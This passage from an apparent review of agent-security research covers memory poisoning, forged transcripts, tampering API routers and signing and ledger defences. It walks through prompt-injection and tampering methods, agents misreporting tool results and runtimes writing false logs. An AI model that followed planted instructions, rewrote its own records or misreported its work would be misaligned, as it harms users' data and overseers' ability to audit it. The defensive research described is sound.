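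The planner compares the list with the user's request, which gives it some resistance to the attack, but the results depended heavily on the task. When the additions fitted the subject of the request, Agent-E gave the attacker's view in 94.7% of runs on matters of opinion and promoted the attacker's product in 78.7% of runs on advertising, but gave the attacker's wrong answer in only 18.7% of runs on factual questions. The agent can look up the answer to a factual question, which gives it something to check the plan against.

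The researchers also tried to make both agents send the user's name, address and date of birth to an outside site during 45 browsing tasks. Without defences, prompt injection and tampering with stored material each succeeded more than 80% of the time. Adding safety rules to the system prompt and tags around web content made prompt injection far less effective. Tampering still succeeded up to 46% of the time on Agent-E, where the researchers altered the plan, and up to 63% on Browser-use, a simpler agent without a separate planner, where they altered the memory. The tags marked web content as data but did not protect the plan, which helps explain the result. Both agents ran on GPT-4o, which has since been replaced.

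These attacks all used direct tampering. In the browsing tasks, another language model tailored the false text to the agent's current activity. A real attacker would need write access to the agent's stored state and good knowledge of its task. Patlan and colleagues argue that such access is realistic because web agents often keep their state on the user's device or with a cloud provider. They cite a publicly accessible database belonging to the AI company DeepSeek that exposed chat histories and access keys.

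### Resumed transcripts

Changing a saved transcript is even simpler. In one experiment in *Ring-0 by Default*, Li and colleagues added a forged record to saved sessions of Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and then resumed them. Each tool loaded the record into the model's input as a user message in all eight of its runs. The tools ignored a record in the wrong format in six of six runs.

Because the runtime itself puts the tampered record in a user message, the chat template gives it the genuine markers of a user's turn, and the attacker does not have to imitate a role. A model that had learned to reject every forged boundary would still accept the record.

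The runtime cannot detect a forged session record that has the right format, because it checks only the format. The file contains no evidence of who wrote it, and the runtime has no independent copy to compare. An operating system avoids this problem because its kernel writes the audit log where ordinary programs cannot change it. A coding agent's tools, however, run with the user's own permissions, so misleading text can cause the agent to alter files that the runtime later relies on. With permission checks bypassed, Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts. Gemini CLI did not, but only because a filter happened to block the form of the command. A cryptographic signature could expose tampering, provided the agent's tools cannot reach the signing key. A checksum stored beside the transcript would not, since whoever rewrites the transcript can also rewrite the checksum.

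Li and colleagues tested only whether the tools loaded the record, not whether a model acted on the false information, which their forged-time experiment did test. They do not consider the behaviour an exploit because the attacker needs write access to the user's files, but they notified the vendors. Resuming a session did not restore its earlier permission mode, which limits the damage somewhat. Text that an agent saved in its memory file returned in the next session on all three tools, and deleting the file left a copy in the transcript.

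### Memories that contain no instruction

A memory can mislead an agent even if it contains no instructions. *Beyond Similarity* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied users who want a model's help with something harmful. The user first mentions a harmless-looking role, hobby or project in ordinary conversation, and the agent stores it. The later harmful request resembles this background, so the memory search retrieves it, and the model treats it as evidence of a legitimate purpose.

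Six models complied with an average of 3.1% of the harmful requests without memory and 19.4% to 23.1% with it, depending on which of four memory systems they used. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced, complied with none of the requests without memory and 17.5% to 22.0% with it.

The attacker in this study is the user, so the study does not show that an outsider could do the same. The ElizaOS experiments come closer to showing this. After the agent's owner had made a genuine transfer through another channel, the agent's accurate history made a malicious transfer request on X look normal, and none of the prompt-based defences stopped it.

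True memories can also cause harm without an attacker. Zhang, Chen and colleagues tested whether personal traits in memory, such as impatience, changed the safety settings in an agent's tool calls, including logging and approval steps. The average failure rate rose from 38.6% without memory to between 61% and 76% with it. Even a system that stored only true memories would need to decide which ones should influence the current task.

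Their defence, MemGate, makes that decision with a small neural network between the memory search and the context. For each memory, it predicts how much each number in the embedding should count for the current request, then reranks the memories. With GPT-4o-mini and the memory of OpenClaw, a personal agent, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 16.8% to 4.4%, compared with 2.5% without memory. It helped less with tool settings, where the failure rate fell from 62.9% to 54.3%. Median search time rose from 1.47 to 1.59 seconds, and scores on a test of long-term recall rose slightly. The memories in the harmful-request test came from an existing benchmark, so these results do not cover an attacker who writes memories to get past the filter.

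### Why a false memory is hard to trace

When a tool returns something false, the record of that one session contains the false text, the agent's reasoning and the resulting action. A false memory splits this evidence across sessions. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a false memory looks like a normal write, using it looks like a normal read, and no single session contains evidence of both.

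An investigator looking into the misdirected payment on X can follow the session record to an entry in the agent's own memory, but the Discord message behind that entry is in a different conversation with another person. If the agent summarised the message before saving it, a search for the attacker's wording may find nothing. *MIND* (2026) notes that the misbehaviour can also be hard to spot, because a false record can influence several turns that each look plausible.

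An agent that acts on a false memory may add evidence for it by saving the outcome as a precedent. The next search then finds two records that agree. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *A-MemGuard* that injections into undefended agents succeeded increasingly often over successive rounds of interaction. If the agent can also rewrite its transcript, investigators cannot fully trust the session record either. Li and colleagues recommend keeping a log outside the agent that nobody can rewrite and that links each action to the input that caused it.

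### Comparing memories with one another

Examining memories one at a time works poorly. Wei and colleagues cite a benchmark in which detectors built on language models missed 66% of poisoned entries, since most looked harmless by themselves. Their defence, A-MemGuard, retrieves several memories for a request and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each piece of reasoning to a path, $\hat{\rho}_i$, which lists the things mentioned and the relations between them. From the retrieved memories $M_r$ it then keeps

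$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i \in M_r : S_{\text{div}}(\hat{\rho}_i, \hat{P}) \le \tau \,\}$$

Here $\hat{P}$ is the set of all paths, $S_{\text{div}}$ measures how far one path departs from the consensus, and $\tau$ is the cutoff. In the main experiments, a language model made this judgement without a numerical score.

The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded from start to finish when the attacker had planted memories directly. The two tasks were querying health records and answering general-knowledge questions. The two retrievers, DPR and REALM, are methods of searching the memory.

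| Model and retriever | Health records, no defence | Health records, A-MemGuard | Questions, no defence | Questions, A-MemGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 36.0% | 23.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPR | 100% | 36.2% | 48.1% | 42.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% | 12.8% | 28.2% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, REALM | 100% | 6.4% | 53.8% | 34.4% |

Wei and colleagues' headline figure, a reduction of more than 95%, describes the retrieval stage on health records, where the rate fell from 100% to about 2% or less. The agent still did what the attacker wanted in 6 to 36% of cases. Against indirect attacks, in which the agent saved the false memory itself, the success rate fell from about 66% to about 25%. These reductions on two old models are useful but well short of the headline figure.

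The defence roughly doubled the number of tokens per task, from 3,600 to 7,800. On harmless tasks involving health records, accuracy fell from 83.0% to 71.3% in one configuration and rose slightly in another. The defence worked better with more memories to compare. In one configuration, attacks succeeded 42.1% of the time with two memories and 4.3% with eight.

A-MemGuard depends on most retrieved memories being genuine. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that it fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries, because the forgeries then form the consensus. It also has nothing to compare when only one memory is retrieved, and the version in *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, skips the check in that case. It would have the same difficulty with a plan or a transcript, since an agent normally has only one of each. Flooding may still leave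 other evidence. In *MemShield*, Deshmukh and Das look for coordinated attacks in the metadata of stored entries as well as in their content.

### Signatures in the agent's reasoning

A-MemGuard also saves each reasoning path it rejects as a "lesson", a pattern that poisoned reasoning has followed before. Before the agent acts, the defence compares the proposed plan with these lessons and makes the agent reconsider if it finds a close match. Each path starts from one memory, so a rejected path identifies the suspect record, but not who planted it.

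The lessons contributed little to security in the one configuration where Wei and colleagues removed them. Attack success rose only from 36.2% to 40.6%, while accuracy on harmless tasks fell from 63.8% to 38.3%.

Their case for such signatures depends on malicious reasoning having a recognisable structure. They extracted relations from harmless and malicious agent interactions in 17 scenarios and found that, on average, less than 1% of the relations appeared in both groups. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because relations extracted from free text rarely repeat exactly, and two sets of harmless interactions might overlap just as little. Comparing two harmless sets would show whether the low overlap has anything to do with malice.

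### Recording where a memory came from

Direct tampering with values that should never change is fairly simple to guard against. Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* describes an open-source tool that checks each such value against a stored hash. Like pinning a tool description, this does not help if the text was already false when it was stored, as when the agent itself saves a false memory. Signing each entry does not help in that case either, because the agent did write the entry and the signature is valid.

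Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, therefore record each memory's ancestry as well as its author. When the agent saves a new entry, the system lists the earlier entries that were in the context and gives each a weight, $w$, for its influence. Every entry has a trust level from 0, for fully trusted sources such as the user, to 3, for outside material. A new entry $c$ gets its level from its parents $P_c$:

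$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p \in P_c} \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

The bracket equals 1 if the parent's influence exceeds the threshold $\tau$ and 0 otherwise, so the entry takes the level of its least trustworthy influential parent. If an agent summarises a stranger's document, the summary inherits the stranger's level, and so does a summary of that summary. The agent can still recall these memories. But when it proposes a sensitive action, such as a payment or an email, a program outside the model checks the memories that influenced the action's details and blocks the action if they come from an untrusted source, directly or through other memories.

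Ouyang and Hou first tested MemLineage with scripted attacks and no live model. Signatures alone stopped entries from an unregistered author, but not false entries that the agent had signed or summaries of hostile text. MemLineage stopped all three. This confirms that the rules work as designed, though scripted attacks give little evidence of how often the attacks would succeed against real agents.

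A small test of the MemLineage defence also had a live model summarise an outside document in one session and use the summary in the next. Without the defence, GPT-5.3-Codex took the harmful action in 25% of 20 trials and GPT-5.4-mini in 20% of 10 trials. With it, neither model did. The samples are too small to rule out a failure rate with MemLineage of 16% for GPT-5.3-Codex or 28% for GPT-5.4-mini.

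Signing and checking an entry takes less than a millisecond, but estimating influence is harder. The simplest method gives every entry in the context full weight. This requires no extra computation but may block actions because of memories that had no real effect. A second model can score the influence instead, which requires another call whenever the agent saves something, and low scores can then make a warning disappear. In one test, the first link in a chain of summaries had a weight of 0.9, and each later link had 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link's weight was $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$, so a system with a threshold of 0.3 would lose track of the outside source. By default, an entry with no parent above the threshold counts as fully trusted.

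The system also relies on correct initial labels. It treats whatever the user writes as trusted, so it would accept the background stories that users planted in the *Beyond Similarity* tests. In a memory store like ElizaOS's, where anybody on Discord can be a user, the runtime would first have to record who wrote each entry and whose money that person may spend.

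## Intermediaries that alter messages, and signed records

Most of the attacks described so far change the text that a model reads. A server that carries messages between the agent and the model can also change what the model writes. Suppose the user asks the assistant to add Dana's meeting, Dana's email is harmless, and the model correctly requests a calendar entry. A third-party server between the model and the runtime can replace that request with one to forward the mailbox, and the runtime will carry out whatever request it receives.

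### What an API router sees

An API router is a server that passes an agent's requests to one or more model providers and returns their answers. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence. The agent sends a request with a key issued by the router. The router checks the key, picks one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key, forwards the request, relays the answer and counts the tokens for billing. Developers use routers to reach many models with one key, to switch when a provider fails, to pay less, or to use models where the provider does not sell directly. *Rewriting the Response Path* (2026) finds that roughly 88% of mainstream agents use a "bring your own key" setup, in which traffic passes through a relay that the user has authorised.

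The router can read the messages between the agent and the provider even though they are encrypted in transit. TLS, the encryption behind secure web addresses, protects a connection between two endpoints, and the router is one of them because the developer has entered its address in the agent's settings. The router decrypts the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the provider. Between the two connections, it holds the instructions, the tool results, any passwords they contain and the model's answer as plain text.

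Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), an account of a study of the router market, gives the example of a reseller that buys from an aggregator, which buys from a larger router, which sends the request to the company running the model. The developer chose only the reseller and cannot see the others.

If a router changes an argument in a tool call and keeps the format valid, the agent has no original to compare it with. The market study tested four agent programs, including Claude Code and Codex, with altered calls, and none of them checked whether the response was intact. At least 99.6% of the altered calls arrived in a form the program accepted, though a permission prompt could still have stopped them from running.

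### Altered input and altered output

A router can interfere with both requests and responses. If it alters a request, it changes the model's context, as the stranger's email did, but it can change any part of that context. It can even rewrite the system instructions, and the chat template will then give the forged text a genuine system label.

If it alters the answer, the model has already finished its work. Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*, write the provider's response as

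$$r = \langle r^{\text{txt}}, r^{\text{act}} \rangle$$

where $r^{\text{txt}}$ is the explanation that the user reads and $r^{\text{act}}$ is the set of tool calls. The router delivers $\tilde{r} = \rho(q, h, r)$, where $q$ is the request, $h$ is the history and $\rho$ is whatever change the router makes. The runtime then acts on $\tilde{r}^{\text{act}}$.

A filter on the prompt finds nothing, because $q$ and $h$ are clean. Training the model to resist injection cannot help either, because $r$ was already correct. The runtime can inspect the altered call before running it, but it has to judge the call from its contents alone.

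The altered call enters the history as the model's own turn, so the false text reaches the model on the next pass. The context then contains a false record that the model decided to forward the mailbox.

### How common tampering is

Liu, Shou and colleagues measured this in April 2026 in *Your Agent Is Mine*. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from Shopify shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, they opened an account on each router, connected a coding agent in a sealed environment and gave it ordinary command-line tasks. They ran every tool call the routers returned and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. A second agent sorted the suspicious cases. They counted a router as injecting malicious code only if it had rewritten a call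 into an attacker-controlled command or software package.

Nine routers did so, one paid and eight free. Two of the free routers hid it. One behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other acted only in sessions that ran commands without asking the user, and only on projects in two programming languages. The researchers also sent working cloud credentials through the routers as bait, and somebody later used the credentials sent through 17 of the free routers. One free router emptied a test wallet that held less than $50 in cryptocurrency.

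These counts are probably too low for the routers in the sample. A short test can miss a router that waits for a trigger, and a router that copies passwords without using them leaves no trace. But the sample represents only the cheap end of the market. Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones, and the researchers left out enterprise and invitation-only services. The study therefore doesn't show that a large cloud company's gateway alters messages. It also doesn't show whether paid routers are safer than free ones. Even if the 28 paid routers were a random sample, one bad case would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.1% to 18%.

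An honest router can also expose its users by passing their traffic to a worse one. Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys, and other people built them into working routers. The decoys carried 440 of strangers' coding sessions, which exposed 99 credentials. In 401 of those sessions, the agent ran commands without asking anyone. Attackers can also break into a reputable router, as they did in March 2026 when they inserted malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used open-source router. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports that the code could read every request and response on affected systems.

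### What the agent's side can do

Liu and colleagues evaluated three defences that a user can install without the provider's help. A policy gate blocks commands that download from unlisted sites or install unlisted packages. Anomaly screening scores each tool call for suspicious features. An append-only log stores every request and response, at about 1.26 kilobytes per entry. It does not prevent attacks, but an investigator can use it later to work out what a router received or changed. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* gives these results for the policy gate and anomaly screening.

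| Defence | Replaced commands | Replaced packages | Tampering that waits for a trigger | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gate | 100% blocked | 100% blocked | Not measured | 1.0% |
| Anomaly screening | 89.0% flagged | 50.0% flagged | 50.9% flagged | 6.7% |

The researchers' own scripts generated all the test calls. When the attacker knew how the gate worked and designed calls to pass it, every one got through. The screening's detection rate depends heavily on how many false alarms the user will tolerate. At a false positive rate of 1%, the screening flagged 43.5% of replaced commands and almost no replaced packages.

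Fu and colleagues tested similar defences on real coding tasks in July 2026, with much worse results. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls by hand, covering harmful commands, planted bugs, data theft and tampered dependencies. They recorded normal runs on three tasks from a benchmark of real software bugs, then replayed the provider's answers with one altered in each run. Each setting had 1,200 runs, one for each pairing of a malicious call with a task.

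Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode blocked none of the calls, whether the alteration was crude or carefully disguised. Restrictive settings made no difference. Claude Code's planning mode instructs the model not to change anything, but this does not stop a call that the model did not write. Some products ask a second model to review risky actions, but that request went through the same router. The tests excluded modes in which a person confirms each action, so these results apply to agents that work unattended.

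Coding performance was mostly preserved. Task success fell by 0.91 percentage points with two DeepSeek models and by about 7.3 points with Kimi-2.7 Code and Qwen3.6-Plus. A developer who checked only whether the bug was gone would often have noticed nothing wrong. The exact sizes of these drops are unreliable, however, because there were only three tasks and one run per pairing.

An allowlist of sites and packages stopped between 30.8% and 44.1% of the malicious calls, compared with 100% for the policy gate in the earlier study. The difference is largely because many of Fu and colleagues' test calls write or edit a file and mention no site or package for the allowlist to check. Reviewing models, connected directly to their providers so that the router could not interfere, stopped between 39.1% and 64.4%. The review did not examine edits to existing files, which made up 49 of the 400 malicious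 calls. Both defences also blocked harmless calls, which made up 30 to 44% of everything the allowlist blocked and 9 to 53% of what the reviewers blocked.

### How a signature protects an answer

Liu and colleagues propose that the provider sign each response, much as mail servers already sign email. The agent could then check the delivered call against the signature.

1. The agent's side picks a random number that it has never used before, called a nonce, and sends it with the request.
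2. After the model has answered, the provider collects the fields that matter into a message $m$. In the proposal these are the model's name, the tool's name, its arguments, the reason the model stopped, and the nonce.
3. The provider writes $m$ in one fixed format, $S(m)$, so that the same content always gives the same bytes, and computes a hash $d = H(S(m))$. Nobody can feasibly find different content with the same hash.
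4. The provider signs the hash with a private key, $\sigma = \text{Sign}_{sk}(d)$, and sends $\sigma$ along with the response.
5. The agent's side recomputes the hash from the fields it received, checks it against $\sigma$ with the provider's public key, and checks the nonce. It runs the tool call only if both checks pass.

If a router changes an argument, the hash no longer matches. If it substitutes an older signed answer, the nonce is wrong. It could also remove the signature, so the agent has to refuse unsigned answers.

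*Rewriting the Response Path* proposes signing only the fields that lead to an action. Routers could then reformat the rest without causing false alarms, but the explanation the user reads would remain unprotected.

Neither set of fields, as described, covers an altered request. If a router adds an instruction to the prompt, the provider will still produce a valid signature for the answer to the altered prompt. *AEX* (2026) covers this case by also binding the signature to the request that the client sent. It lets the client name trusted intermediaries that may rewrite messages, and requires a record of each rewrite. It also lets the client detect added, removed or reordered pieces of a streamed answer.

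Signatures cannot stop a router from copying a password out of a request, because the router can do so before the provider has signed anything. Signing also requires the providers' cooperation, and Liu and colleagues found no major provider that signed its tool calls.

### A valid signature on a false statement

Verifying a signature proves that somebody with the private key signed exactly these bytes. That establishes where the message came from and that nobody has changed it since, but the message can still be false. For example, an attacker who controls the calendar service could make it sign an error saying that Dana's meeting could not be saved when it was, and the signature would still be valid.

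The provider's signature has the same limit. If an email that imitates the user leads the model to forward the mailbox, the provider will correctly sign the forwarding request, because the model did produce it. Similarly, a tool description can match its pinned version and still be false. This limit is why MemLineage records a memory's ancestry as well as its author.

So it helps to ask what the signer of any record could have known. Three systems from 2026 put the signature in different places.

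### Routers in attested hardware

Xie and colleagues constrain the router without involving the provider. Their system, AEGIS, handles messages inside an enclave, a part of a computer that even the computer's owner and operating system cannot read or modify. The hardware computes a hash of the program loaded into the enclave and signs a statement containing that hash, a fresh nonce from the client and the certificate of the encrypted connection. A small program on the user's machine checks the statement and sends the request only if the hash matches the expected value. The encrypted connection ends inside the enclave, which forwards the message unchanged to a provider on a fixed list.

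The signature here shows the client that a known program, which does not alter messages, is handling the traffic. It does not verify any particular answer. This approach has two advantages over signatures from the provider. The router's operator cannot read passwords in transit, and each piece of a streamed answer is protected as it arrives. The second advantage matters because some agents act on a tool call before the whole answer has arrived, so a signature at the end would come too late.

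The researchers' four attacks all succeeded on an ordinary router: replacing commands, replacing packages, delayed tampering and copying secrets. AEGIS blocked all four because its design gives the operator only encrypted text. It added a median of 5.7 milliseconds to a small request, 3.7 of which came simply from relaying the message. A 4-megabyte request took an extra 183 milliseconds.

Users still have to establish that the expected program is trustworthy. Xie and colleagues kept the relay to 851 lines so that a user, or a user's coding agent, could read the source, rebuild it and confirm the hash. When they planted ten faults in the code to test this, Claude Code found all ten and Codex found eight. This is encouraging, but a malicious author might hide a fault better than a researcher does. The operator can also still see the size and timing of each encrypted piece, and others have used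 this information to reconstruct parts of streamed text. A dishonest operator has no reason to install AEGIS, so it protects only users who refuse routers without it.

### Tool receipts

Basu (2026) addresses a different gap in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*. An agent may tell its user that it found five emails when the mail tool returned three, or describe a search it never ran. In Basu's system, the runtime runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, a hash of the input, a hash of the output, the time, the number of results and a few extracted facts. It signs the receipt with a secret key that the model never receives:

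$$\sigma = \text{HMAC}_K(\text{id} \,|\, \text{tool} \,|\, h_{\text{in}} \,|\, h_{\text{out}} \,|\, \text{time})$$

HMAC is a kind of signature that uses the same key for signing and checking. The runtime compares the model's statements with the receipts before the user sees them.

The paper's signature formula leaves out the number of results and the extracted facts, although Basu writes that changing the count would invalidate the signature. Under the printed formula, the signature protects the count and the facts only if the checker recomputes them from the original output. The shared key also limits the receipts' use in audits, because anyone who can check a receipt can forge one.

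The test set had 1,200 responses with inserted errors and 600 without. Basu reports that the system detected 91% of the errors, with a false positive rate of 4% and a delay of about 12 milliseconds. But the six kinds of error had 200 cases each, so the overall detection rate should equal the average of their rates, which range from 78.4% to 94.2% and average 87.2%. Both figures are well above the 68% that the best alternative tested detected.

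Receipts can show whether a model accurately reported what its tools returned, but not whether that output is true. Basu lists compromised tools as outside the system's protection. A false error message still gets a valid receipt, so a model that repeats it accurately to the user will look fully verified.

### Records shared between agents

When agents from different organisations work together, an investigator may have no access to the other side's systems afterwards. *A2A-ForensicTrace* (Alshammari, Assiri and Bahsi, 2026) presents a record designed for this situation under the Agent2Agent protocol, a standard that independent agents use to find one another and exchange tasks. The system hashes each event and each link between events, then hashes those hashes in pairs until one remains, so any later change to an event alters the final hash. It signs the final hash together with a hash of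 the whole file.

The investigator's program first checks the signature and the hashes, and interprets the events only if the record is intact. It then applies six rules to detect conditions such as an agent choosing an impostor that resembles a trusted partner, or a partner using an ability it never declared. The program identified the right condition in all 120 runs that contained one, and flagged none of the 120 matched runs without one. Checking a record took a median of 1.61 milliseconds.

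These figures do not measure how well the system detects tampering, because all 240 records were intact and the researchers did no systematic tests with altered ones. The conditions were also the ones the rules describe, and the model chose the same action every time within each group of 20 runs, so the experiment amounts to little more than twelve repeated cases.

Alshammari and colleagues say that a valid signature does not prove that the record is complete or that the events happened as described, nor does it show why an agent acted or who was responsible. A signature protects the record only from the moment of signing, so the component that captures the events must record them accurately before then.

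### Who can check what the runtime writes

In most agents, that component is the runtime, which writes the log that an investigator will read. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked whether an outsider could check such a log without trusting the runtime. They audited 16 agent frameworks, and none kept a record that would allow this. Three had an append-only log that the runtime itself wrote, and the other 13 had no append-only log.

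Adding hashes to the log does not solve the problem. The researchers gave the coding tool aider a hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before, and then made it write false records. It left out one of the model's replies in 14 runs and invented a sentence in another 14. The chain verified in all 28, because nobody had changed the false records after aider wrote them.

Logs can also be misleading without any tampering. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply, prompted the model again, and saved neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of 28 runs with GPT-5.5, it dropped replies for this or one other reason, and the logs looked complete.

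Careful reading is not enough to catch such changes. Given 115 altered records and the 115 originals, Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered records as altered, along with 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records but also 42% of the originals. Groups of three people, deciding by majority, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the originals. The same models correctly identified from a log what had gone wrong in a task in 74 to 91% of runs, so a reader can explain a run convincingly without noticing that the record is false.

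Dai and colleagues therefore added a ledger kept by a separate process that the runtime cannot alter. It records all traffic between the runtime and the model, every program that starts and every file that changes. If $L$ is the set of entries in this ledger and $R$ is the set in the runtime's own record, $L \setminus R$ contains what the runtime left out and $R \setminus L$ contains what it invented or changed. The comparison is mechanical, apart from a short list of exemptions for text that a runtime may legitimately add.

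In the strictest test, the researchers fixed all the rules before making any of the records, and the two comparisons found 64 of 66 alterations. The search for invented text flagged none of the 84 clean records. The search for omissions flagged 15, and in all 15 SWE-agent had in fact dropped calls. An earlier test found 109 of 115 alterations, but it also flagged 37 of 115 clean records when the researchers applied only the exemptions they had named in advance. A model that knew the rules got 35 invented entries past the original check through one gap. After a one-line repair, all 50 of its further attempts failed.

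In one experiment, researchers rewrote the output of a failing software test so that it appeared to pass, before the output reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic and the record then contained the same false result, so comparing them did not reveal the change. The other half of the ledger had stored the test program's exit code, which exposed the false result in all 11 runs with a failing test and raised no alarm in 14 controls. The check worked because it observed the test program directly, which would not have been possible for a calendar on someone else's server.

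The second writer needs an honest operator as well, since whoever runs the ledger could rewrite it. Dai and colleagues retrieved the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that every one matched the ledger exactly. The provider's copies could also expose a router that altered an answer before it reached the ledger. In that case the ledger and the runtime's record would agree, and only the provider's copy would show the model's original tool call.

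## What misled agents do, and how often

Most of the studies described so far count an attack as a success if the agent does what the attacker wanted, so a stolen mailbox and a wrong answer count equally, even though they affect the user very differently. A misled mail and calendar assistant might send private messages to a stranger, make a payment without permission, give the user the wrong date for a meeting, or run up a bill with useless calls to the calendar tool. These harms overlap, since an agent usually has to take an unauthorised action to disclose anything. They are easiest to sort by what the user loses: secrets, control over accounts and files, accurate information, or time and money.

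### Disclosure of private data

An agent that installs software has to follow instructions written by strangers, usually starting with the project's README, the file that explains how to set the software up. *You Told Me to Do It* (Kao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when an attacker plants a false setup step in the project's documentation. The attacker can edit text files but has no direct access to the agent or the user's computer. The agent can use a terminal, the user's files and an internet connection, and it has little reason to doubt a step that looks like part of the installation.

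The researchers built the test from 500 real README files. At the highest rate they measured, 85% of attacks on a commercial computer-use agent sent private data off the machine. Results were consistent across five programming languages and three positions in the file. Models from four families also followed the planted steps in a simulation. None of the 15 people in a user study detected the attack. With so few participants, the true detection rate could be as high as about 20%, but the result gives no reason to expect users to catch what the agent misses.

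Commercial assistants have had the same weakness. EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, let attackers use planted instructions to extract data without any action by the user, as Cross notes in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (2026).

The browser company Brave demonstrated two more cases. Its *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* describes the first, in which researchers asked Mozilla Tabstack, a cloud-based agent, to summarise a webpage. Hidden instructions on the page sent the agent to a form that the attacker controlled. The agent entered the conversation history in the form, submitted it and never produced the summary. In the second case, a document led Cotypist, a typing assistant, to suggest inaccurate text and display the user's credentials. Cotypist runs on the user's own computer, which keeps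 documents away from a cloud provider but doesn't protect the user from malicious ones.

### Unauthorised actions

In July 2026, Manifold Security showed that an attacker could forge a user's request to Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant, without writing any text for the model to read. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, explains that the assistant has nine built-in tasks and waits for the user to click before it runs one. It did not check whether a click came from a person, so any other browser extension could fake one and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar.

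The attack forges a request from the user. The request comes through the user's own controls, so the assistant's ordinary code, which receives the click, should do the checking. The attacker needs a malicious extension in the victim's browser, which is harder to arrange than sending an email. Manifold rated the flaw high severity by default, and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking" mode, in which the reading happens silently. It was one of four disclosures about AI agents in roughly ten days, another of which concerned poisoned memory.

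Unauthorised actions can also change things outside the agent, as when the ElizaOS agent sent cryptocurrency to an attacker because of a false memory. Such actions are often irreversible, so the main benchmark for current models, described below, focuses on them.

### False conclusions

An agent can also do exactly what the user asked and reach the wrong answer. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces POTEMKIN, a test program that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return, giving the agent false evidence but no instructions. (The first author is not the Zhan of *InjecAgent*.) The main experiments covered more than 11,000 runs on five models from 2024: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.

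In the first half of the study, agents judged claims from a fact-checking collection after retrieving ten passages, of which one, three or five were false. The main measure is the drift rate:

$$DR = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\mathbf{1}[r \neq y] \mid r \neq \bot\big]$$

Here $q$ is a claim, $r$ is the agent's verdict, $y$ is the correct verdict and $\bot$ means the agent declined to give a verdict. The drift rate is the share of verdicts that are wrong. It leaves out abstentions, because an agent that admits uncertainty has not adopted the false belief.

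| Poisoned passages out of ten | Drift rate |
|---|---|
| One | 40.2% |
| Three | 55.8% |
| Five | 57.9% |

Without poisoned passages, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time, so one false passage among ten caused most of the errors. An attacker therefore does not need to control most of the search results to mislead an agent.

The researchers repeated the test with five poisoned passages, which made up half the evidence, on five newer models. These models drifted to a wrong verdict 42.5% of the time on average, compared with 58.4% for the older models. (The 58.4% weights each older model equally, so it differs slightly from the figure in the table.) The newer models' rates ranged from 26.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 52.4% for DeepSeek-V3.2.

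### Wasted steps

The second half of POTEMKIN tests whether agents get lost while following references through a network of 9,878 real scientific papers. To this network, the researchers added fake papers that cite one another in a loop. An agent can get caught in the loop without believing what the fake papers say, as long as it keeps following their references.

Agents visited at least one fake paper in 59.1% of runs. Llama-3 had the lowest rate, 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It fetched a paper and then followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs, and in 7 of those 8 it visited a fake paper. Low engagement can therefore look like robustness. Counting only runs in which the agent used its tools properly raised the rate from 25.3% to 50.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 74.7% to 95.6% for DeepSeek-V3.

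Zhan and colleagues allowed each agent ten tool calls. Runs that entered a trap averaged 3.8 lookups, including 2.0 of fake papers, and 0.54 returns to the first fake paper. This is much milder than the collapse into infinite loops that they describe. The reported waste of about 55% is a share of the lookups made, not of the ten allowed.

They also conclude that resisting false content and resisting navigation traps are separate abilities. To test this, they trained a classifier to predict from the features of a run whether one kind of attack would succeed, then applied it to the other kind. It scored 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, so the features that predict one failure are evidently almost no help in predicting the other.

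A model's resistance to one attack may still be related to its resistance to the other. Of the four older models that used their tools enough to compare, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Of the five newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 had the lowest drift rates and also entered the fewest traps. Nine models are too few to establish a correlation, but these results do not support the paper's suggestion that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Testing for both is still sensible, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 entered 58% of the traps despite its low drift rate.

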